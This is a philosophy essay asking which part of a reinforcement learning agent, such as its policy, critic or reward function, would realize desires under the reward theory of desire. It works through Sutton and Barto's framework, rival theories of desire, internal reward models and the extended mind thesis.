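# Which Component of a Reinforcement Learning Agent Would Realize Its Desires

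## The parts of a reinforcement learning agent and the reward theory of desire

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns how to act from a number, called the reward, that it receives after each action. Neuroscientists use the same mathematics to model how animals learn from good and bad outcomes. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder, first alone and later with Nomy Arpaly, drew on this work to develop a theory of desire. On their theory, to want something is to be built so that that thing triggers reward learning.

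If Schroeder and Arpaly are right, a reinforcement learning program seems capable of having desires. One part of such a program picks actions, another may estimate how well things are going, and the reward usually comes from outside both. If the program had a desire, that desire would have to be one of these parts or some combination of them. One can ask which it would be without assuming that any current program wants anything.

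### The loop and its parts

Sutton and Barto's influential textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) divides every problem into an agent, which selects actions, and an environment, which is everything the agent interacts with. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes their interaction as a loop that runs in time steps. At step $t$ the agent receives a representation of the environment's state, $S_t$, and uses it to select an action, $A_t$. One step later it receives a reward, $R_{t+1}$, and enters a new state, $S_{t+1}$.

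A very small world can illustrate all the parts. An agent begins on a start square. It can leave, which ends the episode (one complete run through the task), or go to a doorway. At the doorway it can again leave, or it can step onto a piece of cheese, which also ends the episode. Stepping onto the cheese gives a reward of +1, and every other action gives 0.

The reward signal is the number that arrives after each step. The reward function is the rule behind it, and it gives the reward to be expected from taking action $a$ in state $s$:

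$$r(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[R_{t+1} \mid S_t = s, A_t = a]$$

In the cheese world this function is 1 for stepping forward at the doorway and 0 for everything else.

What the agent learns to increase is the return, the sum of all the rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, here 0.9. An agent that walks from the start square through the doorway to the cheese collects rewards of 0 and then 1, so its return from the start is $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. Its return from the doorway is 1.

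The policy is the part that does the choosing. It maps each state to probabilities of actions:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \Pr\{A_t = a \mid S_t = s\}$$

An untrained agent might choose its move at random in both squares. A fully trained one goes to the doorway and steps onto the cheese every time.

How good a state is depends on what the agent will do there, so the value function always belongs to a particular policy. It is the return to be expected from a state if the agent follows that policy from then on:

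$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s]$$

For the coin-flipping agent, the doorway has a value of 0.5, since the agent gets the cheese half the time. The start square has a value of $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.225$. For the trained agent, the doorway has a value of 1 and the start square has a value of 0.9, although the rewards are the same. Any state that ends the episode has a value of 0, because no reward follows it.

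The agent has to estimate these values, and the component that holds the estimates is called the critic. The learning rate, here 0.5, sets how far each new piece of evidence moves an estimate. If the critic's estimate for the doorway starts at 0 and the agent steps from there to the cheese, the estimate closes half the gap to 1 and becomes 0.5. A second visit brings it to 0.75. The gap is called the temporal-difference error, and it equals the reward just received plus the discounted estimated value of the new state, minus the estimated value of the old one.

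The last part is optional. A world model is a learned estimate of how the environment responds, that is, of the probability of each next state and reward given the present state and action:

$$\hat p(s', r \mid s, a) \approx \Pr\{S_{t+1} = s', R_{t+1} = r \mid S_t = s, A_t = a\}$$

An agent with a good model of the cheese world could work out that the route through the doorway has a return of 0.9 before taking it. But an agent does not need a model to learn, as Haas points out in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide to the field for philosophers of mind.

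These five formulas contain only states, actions and numbers, and "cheese" is a human observer's word for whatever lies past the doorway. The reward theory depends on whether anything inside the agent represents the cheese, which depends on how designers built the agent and what it has learned.

### What the reward theory requires

A person who wants tea tends to make some, enjoys the thought of it, dislikes being without it and keeps thinking about it. Theories of desire differ over which of these is the desire itself and which are only its usual effects. Schroeder, first in his book *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), argues that desire is an underlying state that typically causes all of them.

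He and Arpaly hold that to desire P intrinsically, for its own sake, is to constitute P as a reward. To constitute P as a reward, an organism must be able to represent P, in perception or in thought. It must also use that capacity in such a way that representing P as being the case tends to produce a positive learning signal, an internal event that strengthens the dispositions that led up to it. Aversion has the same structure, with punishment in place of reward.

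Sutton and Barto use "reward" to mean a number, while Schroeder uses it to mean a state of affairs, such as having the cheese, which counts as a reward for a given creature because of how that creature responds to it. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) retells an example from Arpaly and Schroeder in which Juan, a beginner, is dancing with a more experienced partner. He matches her approach with a step back, she smiles, and his brain releases a positive learning signal. On the reward theory, the smile, or something it signifies to him, such as her approval, is then a reward for Juan, and he desires it. He need not notice that he has learned anything.

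Schroeder identifies a desire for P with a lasting organisation in the creature, such that a representation of P, if one occurs, will contribute to a learning signal. He doesn't identify the desire with the signal itself, because people go on wanting things while they are asleep, when no signal is passing. Pober compares this organisation to the wiring between a light bulb and a switch, which is there whether or not anyone presses the switch.

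In the cheese world, the agent has at least the outline of what Schroeder describes if it contains a detector that registers cheese and the detector's activity helps produce the correction to the critic's estimates. If the +1 instead comes from the environment, where Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward by definition, a learning signal still occurs, but no representation of cheese inside the agent has helped produce it.

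### The rivals and the case against them

The reward theory has several main alternatives. On the action-based theory, the most widely held, to desire P is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring P about. On the pleasure-based theory, it is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems that P and displeasure when it seems that not-P. On the good-based theory, it is for P to appear good to one, much as a face can look like a famous person's. On the interpretationist theory, desires belong to the organism as a whole, and an organism desires P when attributing that desire to it makes the best sense of its behaviour. Functionalism is closely related to interpretationism and also treats all the typical effects of desire as relevant, but it identifies a desire with an inner state that produces enough of them.

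According to a review of Schroeder's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his strongest argument against the action-based theory is that habits and intentions also move people to act, so the power to produce action cannot be what distinguishes desires. Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, which Pober discusses, raises the same problem. Radioman turns on every radio he comes across, but he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it, and it seems wrong to say that he wants the radios on.

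Schroeder's entry *Desire* (2009) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds opposite cases, in which someone seems to have a desire that no action could serve. One can want a committee to decide in one's favour whatever one does, or want never to have been born. A defender of the action-based theory can answer that these are wishes, not desires, and it is hard to see how to settle that without already having a theory of desire.

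Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers are a more radical case of desire without action. These imaginary creatures have rich emotional lives, hoping for sun and dreading storms, but they cannot move. Tan argues in *Can machines have desires?* that such creatures cannot have a disposition to act, because nobody has a disposition to do what they are unable to do (otherwise people would have a disposition to photosynthesise). Yet the Weather Watchers seem to want sunshine.

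The example is good evidence against the action-based theory, if one trusts intuitions about creatures this strange, but it is weaker evidence for Schroeder than Tan suggests. Strawson meant it to support a different view, that desire is bound up with feeling. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, accepts Strawson's argument against the action-based theory but finds hardly any argument for the link between desire and feeling. Strawson specifies only that the Weather Watchers feel, so the example doesn't establish that they have learning signals. Using it to support the reward theory requires a separate reason to think that feeling is inessential to desire.

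Schroeder and those who follow him cite experiments as evidence. Tan relies on a 1991 study in which Lamb and colleagues gave hospitalised heroin addicts injections of morphine or saline without telling them the dose. By Wednesday the patients knew what that week's injection was like, and to get it on the last two days as well, they had to press a lever 3,000 times in 45 minutes. They did this for doses as low as 3.75 milligrams, which they rated as worthless and which gave them no pleasure in separate testing, but not for saline. Tan argues that this was not a placebo effect, in which the mere thought of getting morphine was pleasant enough to work for, because the patients would then have worked for smaller doses too, and they did not.

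Animal research supports the same conclusion. Berridge and Valenstein, also in 1991, made rats eat by electrically stimulating a region of the hypothalamus. The rats ate eagerly but showed none of the tongue movements and paw-licking that rats normally show when they enjoy food. In Berridge's terms, they wanted the food but did not like it.

These results are evidence against the pleasure-based theory. They are weaker evidence for the reward theory, because the evidence that the patients and the rats wanted anything is that they worked or ate. An action theorist can accept all the findings and claim them as support. The Weather Watchers argument against the action-based theory relies on an intuition about feeling, whereas the argument from the drug studies against the pleasure-based theory relies on observed behaviour. Someone persuaded by both arguments might reasonably conclude that desire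 can take either of two forms.

Schroeder answers this with a different type of argument, and the case for the reward theory rests mostly on it. He treats desire as chemists treat water. People pick water out by its familiar features, but water is H₂O, and there could be water that lacked some of those features. In the same way, he argues, one looks for whatever normally causes the actions, pleasures and shifts of attention that people associate with desire. In humans and other mammals he finds a single common cause of these effects, the dopamine-releasing reward system, whose output is a learning signal. Arpaly and Schroeder, in *In Praise of Desire*, call intrinsic desires a natural kind, brain states that commonly cause impulses to act but do not have to.

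The reward theory also has an advantage in explaining the strength of desires. An exhausted mother does less for her child than she would on a good morning, but she wants the child's welfare just as much. This is hard to explain if the strength of a desire is its influence on action. If its strength is instead how much learning it would drive, tiredness and mood can change its effects on action without changing the desire itself.

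The oldest objection to the reward theory is that it is hard to believe. On Schroeder's view, a creature could want sunny days without feeling good about them, minding clouds, or being inclined to do anything about either. He also concedes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that nobody acquires the concept of desire by hearing about reward-based learning. The comparison with water gives him an answer, but only for readers who already think that desire, like water, has a hidden nature.

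The reviewer of the 2004 book suspects that Schroeder equivocates on "reward". In ordinary speech a reward is something deserved or worked for, which shapes later conduct through conscious expectation. In learning theory it is anything that reinforces behaviour. Schroeder's argument works only if both senses pick out the same thing, because he moves from the nature of reinforcement to the nature of reward and then to the nature of desire. Another reviewer, writing about the later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, allows that every desire may have to pass through the dopamine system to affect action but doubts that every desire is located there, since some might begin in judgements about what would be best. Pober raises the possibility of a modified Radioman whose reward system sends the right learning signal whenever a radio comes on but who is otherwise as blank as before. If he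 still seems to want nothing, then the learning signal is not enough for desire either.

The last objection matters most for machines. It is easy to build programs that have a learning signal but nothing like a feeling. Tan takes the theory to imply that some of these programs plausibly have desires, since no one has shown that a learning signal must consist of dopamine or of anything biological. A reader who thinks the modified Radioman has no desires will conclude that these programs have none either.

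### Wanting for its own sake and wanting as a means

The reward theory covers only intrinsic desires. A desire is intrinsic when a person wants something for its own sake, as many people want their children to flourish. It is instrumental when the person wants something merely as a means, such as catching the bus to get to work. Schroeder and Arpaly think instrumental desires need no separate theory because intrinsic desires produce them by combining with beliefs.

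The cheese world has a similar distinction. If the agent wants anything, it is natural to say that it wants the cheese for its own sake and the doorway as a way to the cheese. The reward function gives reward only for the cheese, but the trained agent's value function also gives the doorway a full value of 1. Haas gives a similar example of grinding coffee beans, which has a high expected value because it leads to coffee, even if nobody finds the grinding rewarding.

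On the 2004 version of the theory, a desire is intrinsic if its representation can keep producing learning signals without depending on its association with something else. The doorway does not meet this condition. If the cheese is gone and the agent keeps stepping forward from the doorway, the critic's estimate for the doorway halves with every visit, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 and so on towards zero.

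In animals, it is less obvious which desires are intrinsic and which are instrumental. Schroeder concludes that even the desire for food is instrumental, because it rises and falls with appetite. He thinks a hungry creature intrinsically wants its blood sugar, salt and so on to stay near their set points. The first reviewer objects that a hungry child reaching for a roll surely does not want it merely as a means to that. In the cheese world, the designer settled the question by attaching the +1 to the cheese and not to anything the cheese leads to.

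### What it is for a component to realize a desire

Philosophers often define a mental state by its role, meaning what typically brings it about and what it typically brings about in turn. The realizer is whatever physical or computational state plays that role in a particular creature or machine. A thermostat needs something that registers the temperature. In an old one that may be a strip of two metals which bends as it warms, and in a newer one an electronic sensor. Both realize the same role, and someone who opened the casing could point to the part that does so. To ask which component of a reinforcement learning agent realizes a desire is to ask for that sort of pointing. (The literature also speaks of "realizer desires", which are something else: desires for one particular instance of a thing one wants in general, as when a person who wants to be civil wants not to shout at a drunk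 outside the window.)

Pober describes the method he shares with Schroeder and Arpaly. One starts with the role that common sense gives to desire, looks for what plays that role in the brain, and identifies desire with it if it is a single scientifically respectable kind. There may be no single kind. Paul Griffiths, who developed the method for emotions, concluded that emotion is at least two different kinds of thing and that science should drop the term.

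Which component counts as the agent's desires depends on which role of desire one starts from, and people who agree about the machinery can still reach different answers. Schroeder and the philosopher Carolyn Morillo both identify the dopamine system as the common cause of desire's familiar effects. Morillo holds that the system's activity is pleasure, so desires are episodes of pleasure. Schroeder holds that its activity is a learning signal, which causes pleasure elsewhere in the brain, and that desires are the arrangements that set off the signal.

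The same thing happens with the cheese agent. An action theorist would naturally look to the policy, since it produces the behaviour, and perhaps also to the world model, since on the usual version of the theory the agent must act on beliefs about what leads to what. A pleasure theorist may have nowhere to look until someone says what pleasure would be in a program. A good-based theorist might consider the critic, if an estimate of future reward can count as something's appearing good. An interpretationist would say that the question wrongly assumes some part of the agent could be the desire, when the desire would belong to the agent as a whole.

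Theorists who do explain desire in terms of reward learning also disagree with one another. Pober argues that desire lies in the reward a system expects, while Schroeder and Arpaly tie it to the reward the system receives. On Haas's valuational theory, to desire P is to unconsciously assign P either a reward or an expected value, so her theory also covers instrumental desires. On Haas's view, the doorway is therefore a candidate for something the agent desires, while on Schroeder's it is at most a means to something the agent desires.

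## Why the reward signal usually lies outside the agent

In the cheese world, the +1 comes from the environment. Sutton and Barto would say the same even if the agent were a robot with a built-in cheese detector, because they treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as outside it. A robot's motors, joints and sensors are therefore part of its environment, as are an animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. So is whatever computes the reward, although in animals and robots it is presumably inside the body.

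Sutton and Barto give the example of an office robot that collects empty drinks cans. It has a can detector, an arm, a bin and a rechargeable battery. The reinforcement learning agent is only the part that reads the battery level and chooses whether to search, wait or go back to recharge. The agent gets +1 for each can and −3 whenever the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue the robot. The detector, arm and battery count as part of the agent's environment, even though they are in the same robot.

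The agent-environment boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge. An agent might know exactly how its rewards depend on its actions and still face a hard problem, just as someone can know how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it. Sutton and Barto place the reward outside the agent because the reward defines the task. If the cheese agent could rewrite its reward, it could give itself +1 for leaving the start square and would have nothing left to learn.

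The convention matters more if one accepts Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected total of a number the agent receives. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out what this requires of a goal. They treat a goal as a ranking of possible histories and of gambles between them. The ranking must satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory, which require, for example, that it contain no cycles and compare every pair of options. Someone who finds justice and mercy impossible to compare therefore does not have a goal of this type. The ranking must also satisfy a fifth axiom, about time. Adding the same experience to the start of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that experience, and this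 factor becomes the discount. They prove that a reward function that depends only on the latest experience can express the ranking if and only if the ranking meets all five axioms.

Bowling and colleagues call a goal subjective when the agent can compute the reward from its own observations, and objective when an outside observer supplies the reward. Their result covers both kinds. The reward hypothesis could therefore be true without settling whose goals a reward function expresses, and the +1 for cheese may express only what the designer wants.

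### The argument that a standard agent desires nothing

The convention creates a problem for anyone who holds the reward theory and expects to find desires in a reinforcement learning agent:

1. To desire something is to constitute it as a reward.
2. Only an agent's own internal states can constitute something as a reward for that agent.
3. In standard reinforcement learning, something outside the agent computes the reward.
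4. So no internal state of a standard reinforcement learning agent constitutes anything as a reward.

It follows from 1 and 4 that such an agent desires nothing.

Premise 1 is the reward theory, which people with other theories of desire will reject. Haas could say that the critic realizes desires, and an action theorist could say that the policy does. Denying premise 2 means holding that a reward function outside the agent can still be part of its mind, as some philosophers say a notebook can be part of its owner's memory.

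There are several possible replies to Premise 3. One could move the boundary between agent and environment, which Sutton and Barto allow to fall in different places for different purposes. One could point to agents that learn to produce their own reward, such as those in *Value Internalization* (2024), where a caregiver's feedback trains an internal model that keeps supplying reward after the caregiver is gone. One could also argue that in animals, and in machines built like them, the reward never came from outside in the relevant sense.

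Finally, one could accept all three premises and deny that 4 follows. The most obvious candidate for the learning signal is the temporal-difference error, which the agent computes itself, even if the reward used to compute it comes from outside.

### A critic inside the organism

In *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (2012), Barto warns that the agent in the textbook diagram is only the component of an animal or robot that handles reward-based learning, not the whole animal. The environment includes the rest of the body, and whatever produces the reward signal should count as part of the animal's nervous system.

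In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, including Barto, divide the environment into an external and an internal one. Sensations pass from the external environment to the internal one, where a critic turns them into reward signals. The learner receives these signals together with the state and issues decisions, which the internal environment turns into actions, for instance by moving muscles. The learner and the internal environment together make up the organism. The internal critic is separate from what they call the adaptive critic, the part of the learner that estimates returns.

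They also adopt a distinction from the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz, who defines rewards as objects or events that make us come back for more, and reward signals as what certain neurons produce. His use of "reward" is close to Schroeder's, which refers to a state of affairs. According to Barto, a pat on the head, water when one is thirsty, or a memory can set off a reward signal.

If this picture is right, the argument above uses "agent" in two senses. Premise 2 is plausible if "agent" means the whole organism, since nobody thinks a person's desires have to lie in one learning mechanism. Premise 3 is true only if "agent" means the learner. So a cheese robot with its detector on board could meet the reward theory's condition. Its desire would be the standing arrangement by which the detector drives the learner, and would lie partly on each side of Sutton and Barto's line.

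The rule behind that line is also a poor test of which desires are an agent's own. People cannot change at will what they find rewarding. A parent, for example, cannot decide to stop caring whether the children are well, but no reward theorist would conclude that this caring is part of the parent's environment.

The reply works only for systems that have an internal environment. A program that learns a video game usually receives the change in score directly from the game, and treating the program and the game together as one organism would be arbitrary. Singh and colleagues say that their refinement doesn't materially change the framework. For any system, one still has to find out what computes the reward and whether it does so from a representation of the thing rewarded.

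### Where an internal reward function could come from

For an animal, the obvious answer is evolution, and Singh and colleagues simulate this with a search. A fitness function $F$ scores an agent's whole life. For each candidate reward function $r_A$ in a set $\mathcal{R}_A$, they let the agent $A$ learn in environments $E$ that they sample at random, score each resulting history $h$, and keep the reward function with the highest average:

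$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r_A \in \mathcal{R}_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P(\mathcal{E})} \, \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A), E \rangle} \left[ F(h) \right]$$

In Singh and colleagues' first experiment, the agent lives on a six-by-six grid with boxes in two corners. A closed box always contains food, but the food escapes unless the agent opens the box and eats on the next step. Fitness is the number of times the agent eats. In one version, no food appears for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. They tried 54,000 reward functions, and the best one led the agent to eat more often than any of those that depended only on whether the agent had just eaten or was hungry.

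In the version with late food, the winning reward function gave 0.5 or 0.3 for having just eaten, depending on how many boxes were open. It gave −0.05 for most hungry states but only −0.01 for being hungry while a box was half open. Because the agent was hungry nearly all the time, this small difference was enough to make opening boxes rewarding in itself. During the half of its life without food, the agent learned the way to the boxes and kept opening them, so it was ready when the food arrived.

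The second experiment has a worm at the end of one of three corridors. The agent cannot see the worm until it is on the same square, and once it eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The candidate reward functions combined a reward for eating with a reward for doing things the agent had not done recently:

$$r_A(s,a) = \beta_F \, \phi_F(s) + \beta_c \left(1 - \frac{1}{c(s,a,h)}\right)$$

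Here $\phi_F$ is 1 if the agent has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since it last took that action in that state. Over lives of 10,000 steps, an agent rewarded only for eating ate about one worm on average, because it got stuck. An agent that moved at random ate about 61. The agent with the best reward function, which had a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on novelty, ate about 409.

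These results give a reason why an organism's reward function might differ from the standard that selected it. The fitness function in the second experiment counts only worms, but the best reward function mostly rewards novelty. On the reward theory, someone who inferred the agent's desires from what the search selected for would get them wrong. The results don't show that these agents have desires. The reward function is a short formula in a program, and Singh and colleagues count it as internal by stipulation. A reward theorist would also want to know whether a counter of elapsed steps represents novelty or merely varies with it.

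Psychologists would call box-opening intrinsically motivated and eating extrinsically motivated, but this differs from Schroeder's distinction between intrinsic and instrumental desire. Singh and colleagues conclude that the psychologists' distinction is a matter of degree, depending on how directly an activity bears on reproductive success. Their agents have both rewards from the start, and neither reward depends on predicting the other, so both eating and box-opening would be candidates for intrinsic desires in Schroeder's sense.

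### Reward as progress towards a set point

Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, also want to locate reward inside the organism, but they doubt that calling parts of the mind "environment" achieves this. We can perhaps treat hunger as part of the learner's surroundings, but it is harder to treat moods and moral attitudes this way, and they also change what things are worth. A hamburger is worth less to someone nervous before an exam, and less to a committed vegetarian.

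Animals in nature receive no points for good behaviour, and they do not obviously have a channel for reward apart from their senses. This has been called the reward paradox. The taste of an apple is a sensory observation like any other, so the animal has to work out its value.

Their solution adapts a model of how bodies regulate themselves. The organism represents its present internal state, $\theta_t$, as a point in a space whose dimensions include things like satiety and hydration. It also represents a desired state, or set point, $\theta^*$. The reward for a step is the amount by which it reduces the distance between them:

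$$\delta_t = \lVert \theta_t - \theta^* \rVert, \qquad R_{t+1} = \delta_t - \delta_{t+1}$$

Suppose an animal is 6 units short of food and 6 units short of water. Its straight-line distance from its set point is $\sqrt{36 + 36} \approx 8.49$. Two units of food would reduce that distance to $\sqrt{16 + 36} \approx 7.21$, a reward of about 1.27. One unit of food and one of water would reduce it to $\sqrt{25 + 25} \approx 7.07$, a reward of about 1.41, so the mix is more rewarding. Once the animal reaches its set point, more water brings no reward and may bring a negative one.

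Juechems and Summerfield think people also form set points for things like financial security, professional status and moral worth. A school student might adopt the goal of becoming a lawyer and then choose whatever brings her closer to it, such as studying for exams instead of going out.

Juechems and Summerfield offer a brain-imaging study as preliminary evidence for set points. Participants stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants, and their pay depended on whichever animal they had fewer of. Their choices depended both on how many animals each option offered and on which animal the zoo was short of. Activity in one region of the prefrontal cortex tracked how far a choice corrected the imbalance, independently of the total number of animals. The behaviour is weak evidence for set points, since anyone who simply wanted money would also have balanced the zoo under this pay rule. The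 brain activity is somewhat better evidence, although Juechems and Summerfield point out that the animals were ultimately worth money.

If animals get their rewards in this way, premise 3 is false of them, because the reward comes from comparing two states that the organism itself represents. The account fits Schroeder's theory well in the case of hunger, which he already explains in terms of set points.

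The fit is much worse for the would-be lawyer. Schroeder would say that she wants to be a lawyer because representing herself as one tends to produce a learning signal, whereas Juechems and Summerfield would say that progress towards being a lawyer produces a learning signal because she already has the goal. If having the goal is a desire, then the desire is the set point, and the reward is one of its effects. Juechems and Summerfield admit that they don't know how people acquire such goals. In standard reinforcement learning, an agent pursues a goal because of its expected reward, and they concede that this explanation becomes circular if reward itself consists of getting closer to a goal.

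### Teaching signal and target

In the standard algorithm, reward is a teaching signal, because it changes the critic's estimates on each step. It also sets the target, because the critic is estimating future reward. In the cheese world, the +1 raises the doorway's estimate and also makes 1 the correct estimate. Schroeder defines desire by the teaching role. But someone who asks what an agent wants may be asking about its target, and if something other than the teaching signal can set the target, finding the source of the teaching signal would not be enough to find the desire.

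In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada holds that the reward function captures the agent's aims, the things it seeks for their own sake, and that a designer or biology must specify it in advance. An agent whose reward function favours cheese over grapes may end up with the grapes by accident or because it doesn't know which path leads where. But if its value estimates are accurate and it makes no mistakes, it can only go for the cheese. Learning cannot change this preference, because the reward function determines what counts as an improvement. Sripada concludes that an agent with a bad reward function is not truly responsible for the bad things it does.

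One reply is that an agent might learn its reward function too. Sripada answers that the agent would need a higher-order reward function to do this, and that this higher-order function would be fixed. Another reply compares reward functions to prior beliefs, since people who start with different priors can converge on the truth given enough evidence. Sripada thinks beliefs instead correspond to the value estimates and the policy, because they change with evidence. On this view, the reward function corresponds to the rule that scores beliefs for accuracy, which evidence does not change.

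Sripada allows for tastes that develop. Someone might come to care about the Detroit Lions, an American football team, through an inborn liking for camaraderie and athletic display, and from then on the team itself is a source of reward signals. The inborn basis for such attachments stays fixed. On Schroeder's theory, the fan may well have gained a new intrinsic desire, so if Sripada is right, the fixed part generates a person's intrinsic desires but doesn't include all of them.

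Sripada treats the reward function as the agent's aims partly because learning cannot alter it, and Sutton and Barto place it outside the agent for much the same reason. On his view, the agent's desires would be in the reward function. For an agent whose rewards come from a designer's separate program, this amounts to denying premise 2. One might object that a company's commission scheme shapes everything a salesperson does, and the salesperson cannot change it, but the scheme is not one of the salesperson's desires. The natural answer is that the salesperson wants money for other reasons, whereas a reinforcement learning agent has no further aims that would explain why it pursues reward. This answer depends on the assumption that a trained agent pursues reward, rather than just having habits that reward has shaped.

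### Reward signals as evidence

In *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026), a talk from May, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx argues that different things do reward's two jobs, teaching the agent and being its target, in humans and other animals. Whatever does the teaching should be simple enough to be innate, while the target should be something the agent could plausibly be trying to achieve. He thinks the two main accounts of reward each fail one of these demands.

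Nativists identify reward with innate signals triggered by things like high-calorie food, sex and injury. This view fits reward's role in teaching the agent, but it treats science and love only as means to getting more of those signals. It also implies that the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produces them (wireheading). People see similar behaviour, such as compulsive scrolling, as a problem, and can resist it on reflection.

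On the goal-based view, attributed to Juechems and Summerfield among others, reward is the satisfaction of goals a person has acquired, such as proving a theorem or seeing one's children flourish. But acquiring a goal looks like a kind of learning, and learning already requires a target. Such goals also work very differently from a simple response to calories.

The wireheading objection is strong against anyone who says that people want the reward signal, but weaker against Schroeder, who identifies the reward with the state of affairs that triggers the signal. The objection about acquiring goals applies more strongly to Juechems and Summerfield, because they admit that they cannot say where goals come from.

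On de Font-Reaulx's own view, reward signals are evidence about a quantity he calls basic value, much as signals from the retina are evidence about how far away an object is. In his model, a hidden parameter $\theta$ fixes the basic value $u_\theta(s, a, s')$ of each transition. (This $\theta$ has nothing to do with the internal state in the set-point model.) The agent never observes the true parameter, $\theta^*$. After each step it receives an observation $o_{t+1}$, such as a reward signal, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

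$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \propto P(o_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, \theta) \, b_t(\theta)$$

The agent estimates value by averaging over the hypotheses it still considers possible, weighted by their probability. The standard setup is the special case in which the reward signal equals the basic value.

Suppose the cheese has a basic value of either 1 or 0, and the agent initially considers these equally likely. Eating the cheese produces a positive signal 90% of the time if it is worth 1, and 20% of the time if it is worth 0. One positive signal raises the probability that the cheese is worth 1 to about 0.82, and a second raises it to about 0.95. But if the agent knows that someone has jammed the sensor so that it always reads positive, a positive signal is equally likely on either hypothesis, and the probability stays at 0.5. Such an agent has no reason to jam its own sensor, because doing so would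 only make the signal uninformative. The agent can also learn from evidence other than the reward signal. In de Font-Reaulx's example, someone wants a donut, reads that it has 600 calories and wants it less, without having taken a bite.

If de Font-Reaulx is right, premise 1 is false. The reward signal may come from outside the learner, but that would be no more of a problem for desire than light coming from outside the eye is for sight. Desire would lie in the agent's representations of value, since these regulate its motivation. The distinction between wanting something for its own sake and wanting it as a means would also disappear, because he holds that every motivational state aims to track expected basic value. The cheese and the doorway would differ only in how much value the agent expects from them.

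He adds that the agent need not use Bayes' rule. An ordinary temporal-difference learner can treat the observation as its reward, and in simple settings its estimates converge on the right values if the signal is correct on average. He gives the example of an agent whose basic value is healthy eating but whose signal tracks sugar. Because the signal is systematically misleading, the agent's estimates will never converge on the value of healthy eating.

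This case raises a difficulty for his view. From the outside, a plain temporal-difference learner of this kind would look just like one whose basic value is sugar, since its estimates and behaviour would both follow the sugar signal. De Font-Reaulx cannot appeal to the real goodness of healthy food to tell the two apart, because he defines basic value by its role in regulating motivation and denies that it has to match anything in the world. The donut case suggests a better answer. A person who can read a label and want the donut less has something inside that can correct the signal, which is a reason to say that sugar was never the target. A learner that has only the signal and its estimates has no such means of correction, so it is hard to see what would make healthy eating its target.

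## Whether an outside reward function can count as part of the agent

The argument that a standard reinforcement learning agent desires nothing relies on the premise that only an agent's own internal states can make something a reward for it. Rejecting this premise requires a reason to think that something outside an agent can be part of its mind. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) gives the best-known reason, arguing that a notebook can hold some of its owner's beliefs.

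### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers begin from a rule now known as the parity principle. They claim that when part of the world does something we would readily count as thinking if it happened in someone's head, that part of the world is part of the person's thinking. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players must judge whether a falling shape fits a gap. Rotating a shape 90 degrees mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while choosing and pressing the rotation button takes about 300, and players often press it just to see whether the shape will fit. If a brain implant did the rotating, we would call it part of the player's thinking, so Clark and Chalmers see no reason to treat the button differently.

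Clark and Chalmers extend the idea to belief by comparing two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he writes what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she called it to mind, and they conclude that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook. If he had written 51st Street in the notebook, he would have gone there instead.

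Clark and Chalmers give four reasons for counting Otto's notebook as part of his mind. First, the notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant. Second, he can easily get the information in it. Third, he automatically accepts what he finds there. Fourth, he consciously endorsed each entry in the past, which is why it is there. They are unsure whether a belief needs past conscious endorsement, since people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception.

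Clark and Chalmers place only Otto's belief in the notebook and treat his desire to see the exhibition as an ordinary conscious state. They mention extended desire once, in an aside about a waiter who knows a regular customer's favourite meals. Piredda (2017) defends their view in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, and she too allows that a desire might be stored in a notebook or a computer file.

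The waiter is not a convincing example. If he misremembers and brings liver to a customer who loves trout, the customer will be disappointed. The waiter will have been wrong about what the customer wanted, which would be impossible if his memory were the desire itself.

### Testing a reward function against the conditions

During training, a reward function is as constantly available as Otto's notebook, since a reward follows every action. But Otto consults his notebook before he walks, whereas the cheese agent receives its +1 only after it steps forward. Training also usually ends, and if the designer then freezes the cheese agent's policy and deletes the reward function, the agent still walks to the cheese every time. Clark and Chalmers allow for interruptions, because Otto showers without his notebook and Inga doesn't lose her beliefs when she falls asleep. But a deleted reward function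 is more like a notebook that Otto threw away years ago, which they would find harder to count as part of him.

The agent's limited access to the reward function is a bigger problem. Otto can look up any address at any time, but a standard agent receives only one number per step, the reward for what it has just done. An untrained cheese agent that leaves the start square gets 0 and learns nothing about the cheese. It is as if Otto could read a notebook entry only after reaching the place it describes. Some agents have better access. The designer of a chess program can build in the rules for winning, so the program can work out the reward for positions it has never reached.

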